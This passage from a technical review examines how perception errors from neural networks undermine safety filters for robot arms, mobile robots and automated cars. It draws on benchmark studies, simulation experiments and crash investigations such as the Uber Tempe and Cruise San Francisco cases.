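Glass makes depth estimates worse. In *Enhancing Glass Surface Reconstruction via Depth Prior for Robot Navigation*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 917 indoor images with windows, glass doors and glass tables, and worked out the true position of each pane from its frame or other surfaces in the same plane. They called an image hard if the depth sensor's readings were off by more than 3% on average. Metric3D-v2 had an average error of 17% on the easy images and 39% on the hard ones, and UniDepthV2 had 20% and 50%. Their method, which takes the shape of the scene from the network Depth Anything 3 and the scale from the sensor's more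 reliable readings, had an average error of 17% on the hard images. They also mapped a lobby from a phone's raw depth readings, and the map showed the glass doors as open space, so a planner drew its route through them.

### Partly hidden objects

Deniz and Koçyiğit also measured how detection declines as more of an object is hidden behind other things. They used their complete system, which combines SAM3's masks with laser points to place a 3D box, and counted an object as found if the box was within 4 metres of it.

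| Share of the object in view | Up to 15 m away | 15–30 m | Over 30 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80–100% | 96% | 87% | 68% |
| 60–80% | 96% | 85% | 60% |
| 40–60% | 92% | 79% | 54% |
| 0–40% | 80% | 59% | 33% |

The figure is lower for objects that are hidden or far away, and it falls to a third for objects that are both. But the top left cell covers 24,135 cases, so the 4% that the system missed there come to nearly a thousand, more than the roughly 700 it missed among nearby objects that were mostly hidden. A tolerance of 4 metres is also far too loose for a filter, since a wall at 3 metres could appear at 7 and still count as found.

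*Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested whether a detector's confidence drops when its target is hidden, using objects in clutter. The score was the chance that a detector is more confident in a scene where the target is visible than in one where it is hidden, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Grounding DINO scored 0.50, SAM3 0.46 and OWLv2 0.76. One difficulty is that a detector can be highly confident because it has correctly detected a different object of the same kind elsewhere in the picture. A filter that widened its margins only when confidence dropped would therefore get little help from Grounding DINO or SAM3.

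### From a score to a premise

The margin ε in the wall example has to cover every error, but benchmarks usually report the average. Jiang and colleagues found that MoGe-3 had nearly the same average accuracy on two datasets, with 92.6% and 92.7% of pixels within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth, but it failed on 0.3% of the images in one and 5.5% in the other. Averaging over a whole image also hides local errors. *OptiGeo* (2026) notes that depth errors concentrate around glass doors, windows and mirrors without affecting the rest of the scene. A glass door that fills 2% of the image and appears at twice its true distance adds only two percentage points to the average relative error.

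The largest error in a benchmark is not a safe bound, because errors on other images can exceed it. It may also be too large to use as a margin. Calibrated bounds are meant to be smaller and to hold with a chosen probability.

Adding a second network reduces failures less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest. Jiang and colleagues found that the models tended to fail on the same images. On average across the seven datasets, most of the 11 models failed together on 7.3% of images. For almost every image, some combination of model and setting was right, but picking it required knowing the true distances, which a robot does not know.

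Misses also tend to persist from one frame to the next, as Ravichandran and colleagues warn. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) represents this by giving each object a hidden property, detectable or not, that changes only occasionally. While the object is undetectable, the network never finds it. If an object is undetectable 1% of the time and stays so from one frame to the next with probability q, the chance that n given frames in a row are all misses is

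P = 0.01·qⁿ⁻¹

With q = 0.9, an undetectable spell lasts ten frames on average, and the probability of five misses in a row is 0.66%. If frames were independent, it would be 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The car's tracking software remembers a detected object until the detector has missed it nine times in a row, and five further consecutive misses lead to a crash. Under the formula above, a run of 14 misses still has a probability of 0.25%. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) simulated one car following another. Raising the detection rate above about 75% did not prevent any more collisions, but the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect.

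Detectors also miss objects for long stretches in real recordings. In one scene in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, the detector BEVFusion, which combines cameras and a laser scanner, failed to match a vehicle in its own lane for about 16 seconds, or roughly 160 frames. A safety argument therefore needs the probability of a run of misses. *The missing link* proposes deriving this probability from the rates of particular error patterns in single frames. It uses a separate formula for each condition, because a condition such as rain can cause a whole sequence of errors.

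### Weighting errors by danger

Recall and average precision give a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane the same weight as a child in the vehicle's path. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) describes a street scene in which a detector found five of nine objects and raised no false alarms, for a recall of 56% and a precision of 100%. One of the missed objects was a cyclist whom the car could have hit at a speed likely to kill. The paper's proposed safety score for the scene is zero. *EPSM* (2025) likewise weights each missed object by how necessary it was to perceive it and how severe a collision would be. *Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving* (2026) supplies a dataset with labels for how necessary it is to perceive an object, and these labels take the object's motion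 into account.

Such weights can change which detector looks better. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* compared three detectors on nuScenes. For cars, BEVFusion produced 3,440 false objects and AB3DMOT produced 36,239, so BEVFusion would give a much more comfortable ride. But BEVFusion also had 919 misses that would have called for hard braking, compared with 696 for AB3DMOT. The comparison used one confidence threshold for all the detectors, and another threshold might narrow the gap.

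The weights depend on assumptions about how everyone will move. Between 65% and 93% of the errors in that study fell below its thresholds for danger, depending on the detector, the dataset and the type of error. Its test for possible collisions ignores lanes, and about 90% of the missed cars it rated as critical were outside the vehicle's path. A stricter test, which assumes that every vehicle continues its current motion, kept only 2% of the misses, but it can overlook a car that is about to turn. The paper recommends using the scores to find cases worth examining, not to certify safety.

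These scores cannot establish whether an error leads to a collision. BEVFusion was processing a recording during the 16-second miss, so the error could not affect the car, and both vehicles slowed and stopped. If a filter had been acting on its output, the car might have hit the vehicle ahead, or a later detection or another sensor might have stopped it in time. The robot's movement also changes the images the network receives. Jiang and colleagues found that 10 of the 11 depth models estimated scale more accurately with objects on a table than with the table empty. As a robot approaches a blank wall, the rest of the room leaves its view, so its distance estimates may get worse just as it has less room to stop. Testing on a fixed set of photographs would not reveal this.

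## Robot experiments with filters built on neural perception

To find out whether perception errors lead to collisions, researchers run complete systems, with a camera, a filter and a moving robot, and count the collisions. Collisions can also happen because the filter guards only part of the robot or because the motors do not follow its commands exactly. To isolate the effect of perception errors, researchers have to keep the filter the same and change only its input, for example from a network's estimates to the true positions in a simulator. They have made this swap in experiments on driving and robot arms, but many experiments change several things at once.

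### A filter for one object on the table

AEGIS, a robot-arm filter by Hu and colleagues, corrects the commands of a vision-language-action (VLA) policy, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into arm movements. A vision-language model picks the one object most likely to be an obstacle. AEGIS then checks the policy's command 20 times a second and keeps the gripper away from an ellipsoid around that object.

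The theorem behind AEGIS applies only if the vision-language model has picked the right object and the ellipsoid encloses all of it, and each perception step can break these conditions. If the model names the milk carton when a wine bottle is in the way, the filter protects the carton instead of the bottle. Even when the model names the right object, the 20% of depth points that the software discards as too far from the centre may include parts of it. On a thin bottle 20 centimetres tall with evenly spaced points, this would cut 2 centimetres off each end. The fitted ellipsoid extends beyond the remaining points and may still cover the missing ends, but this isn't guaranteed.

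To test AEGIS, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated tasks, such as putting a bowl on a cabinet, with everyday objects added as obstacles. Each task has one version with the obstacle close to the target (Level I) and one with it in the arm's path (Level II). Each version has 50 random arrangements, for a total of 1,600 episodes. The policy was π0.5, a widely used VLA model, and the team ran it with a gripper that could only shift position and with one that could also rotate.

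| Gripper motion | Collisions avoided, no filter | Collisions avoided, AEGIS | Tasks completed, no filter | Tasks completed, AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position only | 18.7% | 77.9% | 50.9% | 68.1% |
| Position and rotation | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

The filter also helped the arm finish its tasks, because an unfiltered arm sometimes knocks over an obstacle that then hides the target. But avoiding an obstacle can push the arm into positions that are rare in the policy's training data, such as high above the table, and the policy sometimes fails to return to its task from there.

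Collisions still occurred in 22% of episodes with the position-only gripper and 31% with full motion. Hu and colleagues mainly blame perception, saying the system picked the wrong object, estimated its position wrongly or fitted too small an ellipsoid. They add that the links behind the gripper are unprotected and occasionally hit things. They do not report how many collisions each cause produced, so their results cannot confirm this explanation.

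They also plot h during a run and treat its staying positive as evidence that the filter keeps the arm safe. But the filter computes h from the fitted ellipsoid, so h could stay positive even if the ellipsoid left out half the object. The log from the robot that stopped too close to the wall was misleading in the same way. The team then tried AEGIS on a real arm in two tasks and reports that the arm avoided obstacles it hit under the unfiltered policy, but gives no counts.

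### How many collisions perception causes

*Your Model Already Knows* presents KNOWS, another filter for VLA policies, and compares it on SafeLIBERO with a simplified version of AEGIS. The simplified version takes the obstacle's outline from the simulator at the start of each episode, so it cannot pick the wrong object or draw a wrong outline. The arm still collided in 21% of the episodes with static obstacles on average, compared with 82% without a filter. The rate with the simplified filter ranged from 4% to 36%, depending on the group of tasks and the level. This suggests that a substantial share of the collisions have causes other than a wrong object or outline.

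Some of the remaining collisions involved the elbow and upper arm, because this filter also guards only the gripper. The paper mentions another possible weakness, which is that its barrier function relaxes a condition that earlier work used to certify safety. The function is

h = n·(c_R − c_O) − √(nᵀQ_R n) − √(nᵀQ_O n)

Here c_R and c_O are the centres of the ellipsoids around the gripper and the obstacle, the matrices Q_R and Q_O describe their shapes, and n is a unit vector. The first term is the distance between the centres along n, and the square roots measure how far each ellipsoid extends in that direction, so h is the gap between them along n. If h is at least zero, a plane fits between the ellipsoids and they cannot overlap. The relaxation is therefore safe as long as h actually stays at or above zero.

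The steps meant to keep it there are more doubtful. The filter uses a linear approximation of how h changes with each movement. A separate controller, which the filter does not model, then turns the corrected command into joint movements and follows it only approximately. The paper does not measure how many collisions either step causes.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal and Raghunathan, 2026) makes a more direct comparison. Its filter builds the ellipsoid much as AEGIS does, but can also guard the wrist and forearm. Agarwal and Raghunathan ran the filter with obstacle shapes and positions estimated from images and simulated depth readings, and again with the exact values from the simulator. The table gives the share of episodes with a collision.

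| Guarded parts of the arm | Estimated obstacle | Exact obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper only | 31.3% | 21.9% |
| Gripper, wrist and forearm | 25.2% | 14.4% |

The first column comes from static SafeLIBERO scenes, and the paper implies that the second does too. With only the gripper guarded, exact geometry lowered the 31.3% collision rate by 9.4 percentage points, eliminating 30% of the collisions. Guarding the wrist and forearm as well lowered it by another 7.5 points. Perception therefore caused a substantial share of the collisions, but most had other causes. This probably holds for AEGIS too, since Agarwal and Raghunathan reran it on the same scenes and found collisions in 30.8% of episodes, close to the original 31%.

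Several things could explain the 14.4% that remained with an exact obstacle and a better-protected arm. The elbow and upper arm were still unguarded. When the optimisation problem had no solution, the software executed the policy's original command, even if it was unsafe. The filter also predicted the movement of the wrist and forearm from a simplified model of the joints.

SafeLIBERO's code counts a collision whenever the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, even if the robot never touched it. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's tests with moving obstacles, the simulator recorded contact between robot and obstacle in 82% of the collisions without the filter but only 48% of those with it. The theorem behind AEGIS covers contact with the gripper, so it would not rule out a bowl in the gripper nudging the obstacle.

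Agarwal and Raghunathan also deliberately shifted the ellipsoid away from the obstacle to measure how position errors affect the filter's benefit, defined as the reduction in collisions compared with no filter. The filter kept 92% of its benefit with a shift of 25 millimetres and 73% with a shift of 50 millimetres. The typical error of the fitted centre was 21 millimetres, so ordinary position errors probably explain only a small part of the collisions, though missing the obstacle completely would eliminate the benefit.

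### Obstacles that move

KNOWS updates the position of every object at each control step, because an ellipsoid becomes wrong as soon as someone moves the object. The updates use a segmentation network that takes about 19 milliseconds per image. KNOWS treats everything as an obstacle except the object that the policy is reaching for. It identifies that object from the policy's internal attention values, which indicate the parts of the image that most influence the next movement. If two objects have similar values, the filter treats both as obstacles.

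*Your Model Already Knows* adds a third level to SafeLIBERO, in which an obstacle slides to a new place in 1.5 seconds. With the one-time outline from the simulator, the arm collided in 50% to 90.5% of episodes, depending on the group of tasks. The average was 71%, only slightly better than the 76% without any filter. With KNOWS, the range was 14% to 34%. In static scenes, however, KNOWS, which relies on a network at every step, did worse than the one-time outline, with collisions in an average of 27% of episodes compared with 21%. Perception may not explain all of this difference, because the two filters also guard different sets of objects.

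Agarwal and Raghunathan's filter finds the object once and then follows it with optical flow, a method that tracks small patches of an image from frame to frame. In one test, the obstacle moved 300 millimetres and stopped. The team replaced the parts of the perception system one by one with exact values:

| Information about the obstacle | Episodes with a collision |
|---|---|
| No filter | 46.0% |
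| Estimated shape, position fixed at the start | 30.3% |
| Estimated shape, tracked motion | 22.4% |
| Estimated shape, exact motion | 20.2% |
| Exact shape, exact motion | 18.4% |

The fixed-position run used a different text description of the object, so only the last three rows are strictly comparable. In those rows, tracking errors account for 2.2 percentage points and shape errors for 1.8. The other 18.4 points remain even when the filter has perfect information about the obstacle.

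Running the detector repeatedly did worse than tracking, although it would seem safer. With a stationary obstacle, the share of episodes with a collision was 8.8 percentage points higher with repeated detection than with the one-time fit, because the shape of the ellipsoid changed from one fit to the next. Each new ellipsoid makes h jump, and the filter's proof does not cover such jumps.

In six of 624 episodes, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong object name, and the filter guarded the wrong object. These errors could not be detected from the overall collision rate, which was the same with corrected names.

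Tracking with a single camera has another limitation, because a pixel gives the direction to an object but not its distance. Agarwal and Raghunathan's tracker estimates the distance by assuming that the object stays at its original height. If someone lifts the object in front of a camera that looks down at the table, the tracker places it farther away than it is. The team also ran the filter on a small real arm while a person moved the obstacle by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in three of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it.

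### Filters that learn the danger from images

An ellipsoid is a poor description of some dangers, such as spilling a drink or toppling a tower of blocks. Latent safety filters use neural networks instead of explicit geometry. One network, the encoder, compresses the camera images into a list of numbers, the latent state z. Another learns from labelled examples to compute a margin ℓ(z), which is negative if the state counts as a failure. The filter then computes the value function V of reachability analysis from z instead of a measured state.

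These filters need the next latent state to compute V, and many get it from a world model, a network trained on recordings to predict how each action changes the latent state. The filter replaces an action when the predicted V is too low. In such a system, the perception, the model of motion and the definition of danger are all learned, so it is harder to tell which part caused a failure.

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, separated two of these causes. They trained the same kind of filter once on exact object positions and once on camera images, which the encoder of a VLA model had turned into a latent state. The filter also received an instruction such as "avoid the milk box". The team tested it in 50 simulated scenes per task, with either one filter for each object or a single filter for all of them. These are the collision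 rates:

| Task and filter | No filter | Exact positions | Camera images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing, one filter per object | 76% | 48% | 56% |
| Grabbing, shared filter | 76% | 46% | 46% |
| Wiping, one filter per object | 84% | 18% | 58% |
| Wiping, shared filter | 84% | 48% | 72% |

In the wiping task, using camera images instead of exact positions raised the collision rate by 24 to 40 percentage points. In the grabbing task the increase was 8 points or none, and with 50 scenes, 8 points is only four scenes. Even with exact positions, the arm collided in 18% to 48% of scenes, so the learned value function was also unreliable. The comparison does not show which part of the vision system was at fault. One possible cause is a step that averages all the image features into one list, which may make the positions of objects less precise.

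In a third task, stacking blocks, the filter sometimes steered the arm partly out of the front camera's view. The wrist camera did not make up for this, so the filter had to evaluate the next action without full information about the arm's position. This is a closed-loop failure, because the filter's own correction made its input worse. None of these experiments isolates how the uncertain scale of a single image affects a latent filter.

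Tabbara and colleagues also considered using vision-language models to label failures for training. They tested 11 models on 500 images, half of which showed a violated instruction. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 56% of the violations and 95% of the safe cases, while two models recognised no violations. A filter trained on the models' labels would have learned that many collisions are safe, so the team took the labels from the simulator.

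### Dangers missing from the latent state

Sometimes the images do not contain the information that determines safety. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a real robot arm hold a pan of wax on a hotplate. The filter was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. It did so in all 20 trials with colour and infrared cameras, but failed in 17 of 20 with the colour camera alone. The arm and the task were the same, so the missing infrared camera probably caused the failures, although the team had to train a separate world model for each set of sensors.

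Kim and colleagues also measured how much the images say about safety. If Y is the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the image, the measure is

(H(Y) − H(Y|X)) / H(Y)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the image, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The result is 0 if the image gives no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. The team's estimate was 0.22 for colour images of the wax and 0.80 for infrared ones. Accuracy differed much less, at 87% and 97%, because most examples had the same label and a classifier could score well without recognising the rarer one.

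In a second task, the arm tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. Colour images show a spill once it happens, and scored 0.96 on the same measure, but they do not show beforehand whether the bottle is full. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the world model with only a colour camera predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. With a touch sensor on the gripper, this happened once. Testing whether a network recognises a failure in progress would therefore not have revealed the problem.

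The remedies in the paper reduced the danger but made the filters more cautious. For the wax, the team trained a world model to predict infrared images from colour ones. Using only a colour camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but often much earlier than necessary. It had learned that lifting helps, but colour images still did not show how hot the wax was.

For the bottle, the team used 50 recorded spills to set each filter's threshold so that about 12% of spills would get through. Each filter then let the arm pour in 14% of trials with a full bottle. With an empty bottle, where pouring was harmless, the filter with the touch sensor allowed pouring in 60% of trials, compared with 18% for the filter without one.

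A danger can also be visible in the image but absent from the latent state. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian tested this in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), using a simulated ball in a maze with a movable block. The filter received the ball's position and speed directly, but the block appeared only in the camera images. The team compared an encoder from a world model trained without safety labels, one from a world model that also learned to predict the labels, and a separate encoder trained only on the labels.

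The team created 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so the test isolates what the encoder keeps of the image. In each pair, the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. With the first encoder, the latent states of the two scenes were almost identical, and the filter's output was the same for both scenes in every pair. The filter distinguished the scenes in 10% of pairs with the second encoder and 86% with the separate encoder.

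To measure how cautious such a filter has to be, Mootz and colleagues grouped similar latent states and actions into cells. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one dangerous one, a filter that gives a single answer per cell must block all ten to stop the dangerous one. They call the share of safe actions that fall in such mixed cells the overlap, and this kind of filter must block at least that share to stop every dangerous action in the data. Real filters can make finer distinctions within a cell, so the team also trained a filter on each encoder and set its threshold to let through about 2% of dangerous actions.

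| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Dangerous actions let through, all | Dangerous actions let through, block only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model without labels | 96–97% | 30% | 1.8% | 15.3% | 39% |
| World model with labels | 94–96% | 32% | 2.1% | 11.6% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 72% |

All three filters met the 2% target on average, but the first let through 15% of the dangerous actions that involved the block. Its average stayed low because collisions with the walls were more common and were easy to predict from the ball's position. The first filter also blocked so many safe actions that the ball often failed to reach its goal. Without a filter, the ball reached 72% of its goals, the same as with the separate encoder, but far more runs ended in a collision.

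Some of this caution comes from the small classifier that makes the decision, rather than from perception, since a filter that received the exact position of the block still rejected 26% of safe actions. The overlap also depends on cell size. With twice as many cells for the latent state, it fell to about 85% for the first encoder and 37% for the separate one. The results come from one maze and one world model.

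### Situations outside the training data

A world model can also fail because its training data included nothing like the current situation. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that approaches a forbidden area missing from the recordings. The world model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place, so the filter let it drive on.

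Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree:

u = H(average of the predictions) − average of H(each prediction)

H again stands for uncertainty. If all the networks predict the same wide range of outcomes, the two terms are equal and u is zero, so randomness that all the networks predict does not raise u. If each network predicts a different outcome with high confidence, u is large. The filter treats states with a large u as failures, even if no labelled example resembles them.

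Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe in simulation on a robot that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three. Across 1,000 starting positions, the stack fell in 41% of runs without a filter, 30% with an ordinary latent filter and 20% with UNISafe. The share of runs that ended without success or failure rose from 1% to 8%. They state that UNISafe does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The experiment also does not isolate perception, because the networks' predictions can differ over an unfamiliar image or over an unfamiliar movement in a familiar scene.

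Networks trained on the same recordings can also agree on a wrong prediction, which keeps u low. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) shows this with a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast as expected in a slippery zone. The disagreement stayed below UNISafe's alarm threshold until the car crashed. The images were correct and only the motion was unusual, so this crash was not a perception failure.

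Cao and Bansal instead compare the world model's last prediction ẑ with the latent state z that the encoder computes from the next image. Their filter considers a range of states around the prediction, which widens as recent differences grow, and uses the lowest value of V in that range. They tested it by replaying recorded movements that had succeeded or failed on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. In one condition, where the images were ten control steps old (about two-thirds of a second), their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best of the three others. This condition changes only the observations, so it isolates the effect of one perception fault, delay.

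Comparing the prediction with the image cannot reveal an object that the encoder leaves out. In the maze with the block, the predicted and observed states would both omit the block, so they could match perfectly while the ball rolled towards it.

### Copying a filter that has exact positions

Another approach is to train a network to imitate a conventional filter. In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, the teacher is a CBF filter that runs in a realistic simulation of the robot's surroundings and is given the positions of walls and a walking person. The student network receives three recent colour images, the robot's speed and the planned command. Training minimises the squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's command. On the real robot, the student needs no depth sensor or map.

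The designers let the teacher react to a person only if that person was within the camera's field of view in at least one of the three images. Suppose the teacher also stopped for a person outside the camera's view, who was present in half the training scenes, and otherwise drove at 1 metre per second. The student would receive the same images in both cases and would minimise its average squared error by choosing 0.5 metres per second, which is wrong both times. The restriction makes the task learnable, but it also means that the student never learns to slow down for people who might be out of view.

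The teacher also has to estimate the person's speed from recent positions, and it subtracts from h a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty of this estimate. The paper describes the margin as a precaution and does not claim a guaranteed probability of safety. The teacher rarely changes a command, so a student could achieve a small average error by copying the planned command and ignoring the images. To prevent this, the designers also require the student to report during training whether a person is in view.

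The paper reports that its filter led to fewer collisions than earlier camera-based CBF filters in simulation, and fewer than the unfiltered navigation policies on a real robot. Neither comparison isolates the effect of perception, since the filters differ in design as well as input. Running the student and the teacher on the same scenes would come closer, although the gap between them would include imitation errors as well as perception errors. Even with perfect images, the teacher's proof would not extend to the student, because the teacher solves an optimisation problem with an explicit condition on h, while the student outputs a command directly without checking any constraint.

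## Perception failures in road accidents and recalls

Automated cars on public roads also rely on learned perception, and after a serious crash investigators sometimes publish a second-by-second record of what the software registered. No public evidence indicates that any of the vehicles described here carried a formal guarantee of the kind a CBF or reachability filter provides, so these cases show which perception failures occur in use but not that such a guarantee failed. One can still ask which of a filter's premises would have been false if the car had carried one. An object may be missing from the software's picture of the road, have the wrong label or position, be hidden from the sensors, or appear too late.

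### A pedestrian whose label kept changing

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo SUV, was driving itself at about 45 miles per hour (20 metres per second), with an operator on board to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's data, which contained no report of a sensor failure.

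Uber's software labelled each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", meaning unknown. It predicted an object's path by combining the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on the label. For example, a vehicle's goal was usually to follow its lane. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the earlier positions. An "other" object had no goal, so the software treated it as stationary.

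| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (laser scanner, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8–2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
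| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

The software never predicted that the woman would walk across the road, though she was doing so the whole time. It also never labelled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

At 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software planned to steer around the pedestrian on the right, as if she were standing still. By 1.2 seconds, she had walked too far for that plan to work, and avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added because of concerns about false alarms. After the delay, the permitted braking could not prevent the collision, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at about 39 miles per hour.

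Because of the wrong predictions, the car no longer had time to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by at most 5 metres per second squared each second. Under these limits, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 42 metres to stop, so it must start braking 2.1 seconds before it would otherwise reach the obstacle. At that moment, the software was predicting that a bicycle would ride along the next lane.

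A benchmark that ignores labels would have counted the woman as detected. A safety filter, however, would have used a false estimate of her motion, in the term ∇ₒh·ȯ, because the software had labeled her wrongly. A filter can often ignore labels, but they matter when the software uses them to predict where an object is heading, or discards the object's history when its label changes.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber itself then ran the recorded sensor data through a newer version, which labelled the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version contained other changes too, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping earlier positions.

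Perception was only one of the causes of the crash. The operator was looking down for most of the last six seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In a simulation by Volvo, that system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement, but Volvo assumed ideal sensors, so the simulation did not test perception.

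### A pedestrian under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her, stopped, then moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres. The engineering firm Exponent analysed the crash for Cruise, which included a redacted copy of the analysis in a filing to a California regulator (Cruise, 2024). *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) merges the published timelines into one.

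| Seconds from impact | What happened | What the taxi's software registered |
|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | The pedestrian walks near the junction | A pedestrian, whom it tracks |
| −4.8 | She walks into the Nissan's path | Predicted paths for her and the Nissan that could meet |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | No predicted conflict with the taxi's own path |
| −2.0 to −0.3 | The Nissan carries her, then throws her off | A pedestrian, but only intermittently |
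| −0.78 | She lands 6.5 metres ahead of the taxi | No reason to brake |
| −0.25 | She lies in the taxi's lane | Occupied space ahead, so it brakes and steers |
| 0 | The front bumper hits her | A collision from the side |
| 1.83 | She is under the taxi | A need to pull over, so it drives on |
| 5.8 | The taxi is dragging her | A mismatch between the wheels, so it stops |

The taxi came to its final stop 8.8 seconds after the impact.

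Exponent concluded that the taxi might have hit the pedestrian even if it had reacted to the first collision. That is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own figures, which show that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have avoided contact. The first collision happened about two seconds before that point. Koopman argues that the taxi should have treated the pedestrian stuck in traffic, and then the collision a few feet away, as warnings. Those warnings mattered because a car that waited until she landed in its lane would have had to brake immediately to avoid her.

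The software compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the taxi's path, but did not account for a possible collision between the woman and the Nissan. This failure fits none of the premises listed above, because the software had labelled and located both correctly. In a filter, h would have dropped suddenly as an obstacle appeared well inside the sensors' range rather than at its edge.

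The errors after the impact concerned position. The software used the woman's last tracked position to decide where the collision had occurred. The taxi's body hid most of her from the laser scanners used for this, leaving only her raised leg, bent towards the next lane, visible. The software therefore placed her beside the taxi and chose to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The taxi was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but its map showed the edge of that lane in the wrong place.

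A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs until the taxi's final stop. The software detected the legs briefly but did not label or track them. The missing label did not affect the decision to drive on, because after a collision the software treated everything except motor vehicles and other large objects as a possible pedestrian.

A safety filter would first have had the wrong position for the woman, and then she would have been hidden from it. Even with her correct position, a standard control barrier function (CBF) filter might not have been enough, because it moves the car away from an obstacle once the barrier function h is negative, and a car with a person underneath has to stay still.

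Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles the following month. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle recalls in the United States, quotes the company as saying that the software might make an autonomous vehicle (AV) pull over after hitting a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground in the path of the AV".

### Gates, floods and construction zones

The public record is much thinner for recalls. In May 2025 the driverless taxi company Waymo recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles because they could hit chains, gates and similar barriers. InsideEVs counts seven such collisions by the time NHTSA opened its inquiry in May 2024 and nine more by the end of that year. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* lists no injuries. According to NHTSA, all the vehicles had new software by 26 December 2024. CBS News quotes the recall report's statement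 that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions.

These documents don't show which premise would have failed. The network may have missed a chain, as networks often miss thin objects in benchmarks, or placed it too far away. The software may also have detected the chain correctly but treated it as something a car can drive through, in which case the error would have been in the definition of danger.

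A 2026 recall is closer to this last kind of failure. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable on a faster road. A filter helps here only if its safe set excludes deep water, however well the network recognises it. Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 as an interim measure, but it was still developing a permanent remedy when NHTSA acknowledged the recall.

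Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026) describes cars that might drive into freeway construction zones at speed. It gives two possible reasons, which may occur together. The software may fail to recognise the zone, which for a filter is a missing object. Or it may give too much priority to avoiding other hazards, a conflict between constraints like the one Derajić described for new and old obstacles.

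Some traffic rules have little to do with distance. A filter that only keeps a car away from objects would let it pass a stopped school bus when the road is clear, even where the law requires drivers to wait. In December 2025 Waymo decided on a recall over how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, after 12 citations and no collisions, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*.

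Cruise has issued recalls both for mispredicting other vehicles' movement and for braking at false alarms. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* concerns software that could wrongly predict the movement of articulated vehicles, a problem similar to the one in Tempe, and that had led to one collision. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* concerns unexpected braking. One trigger was a mistaken response to a perceived risk ahead. Braking for such a false alarm is not always safe on a busy road, because a vehicle close behind could run into the car.

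### Driver assistance in poor visibility

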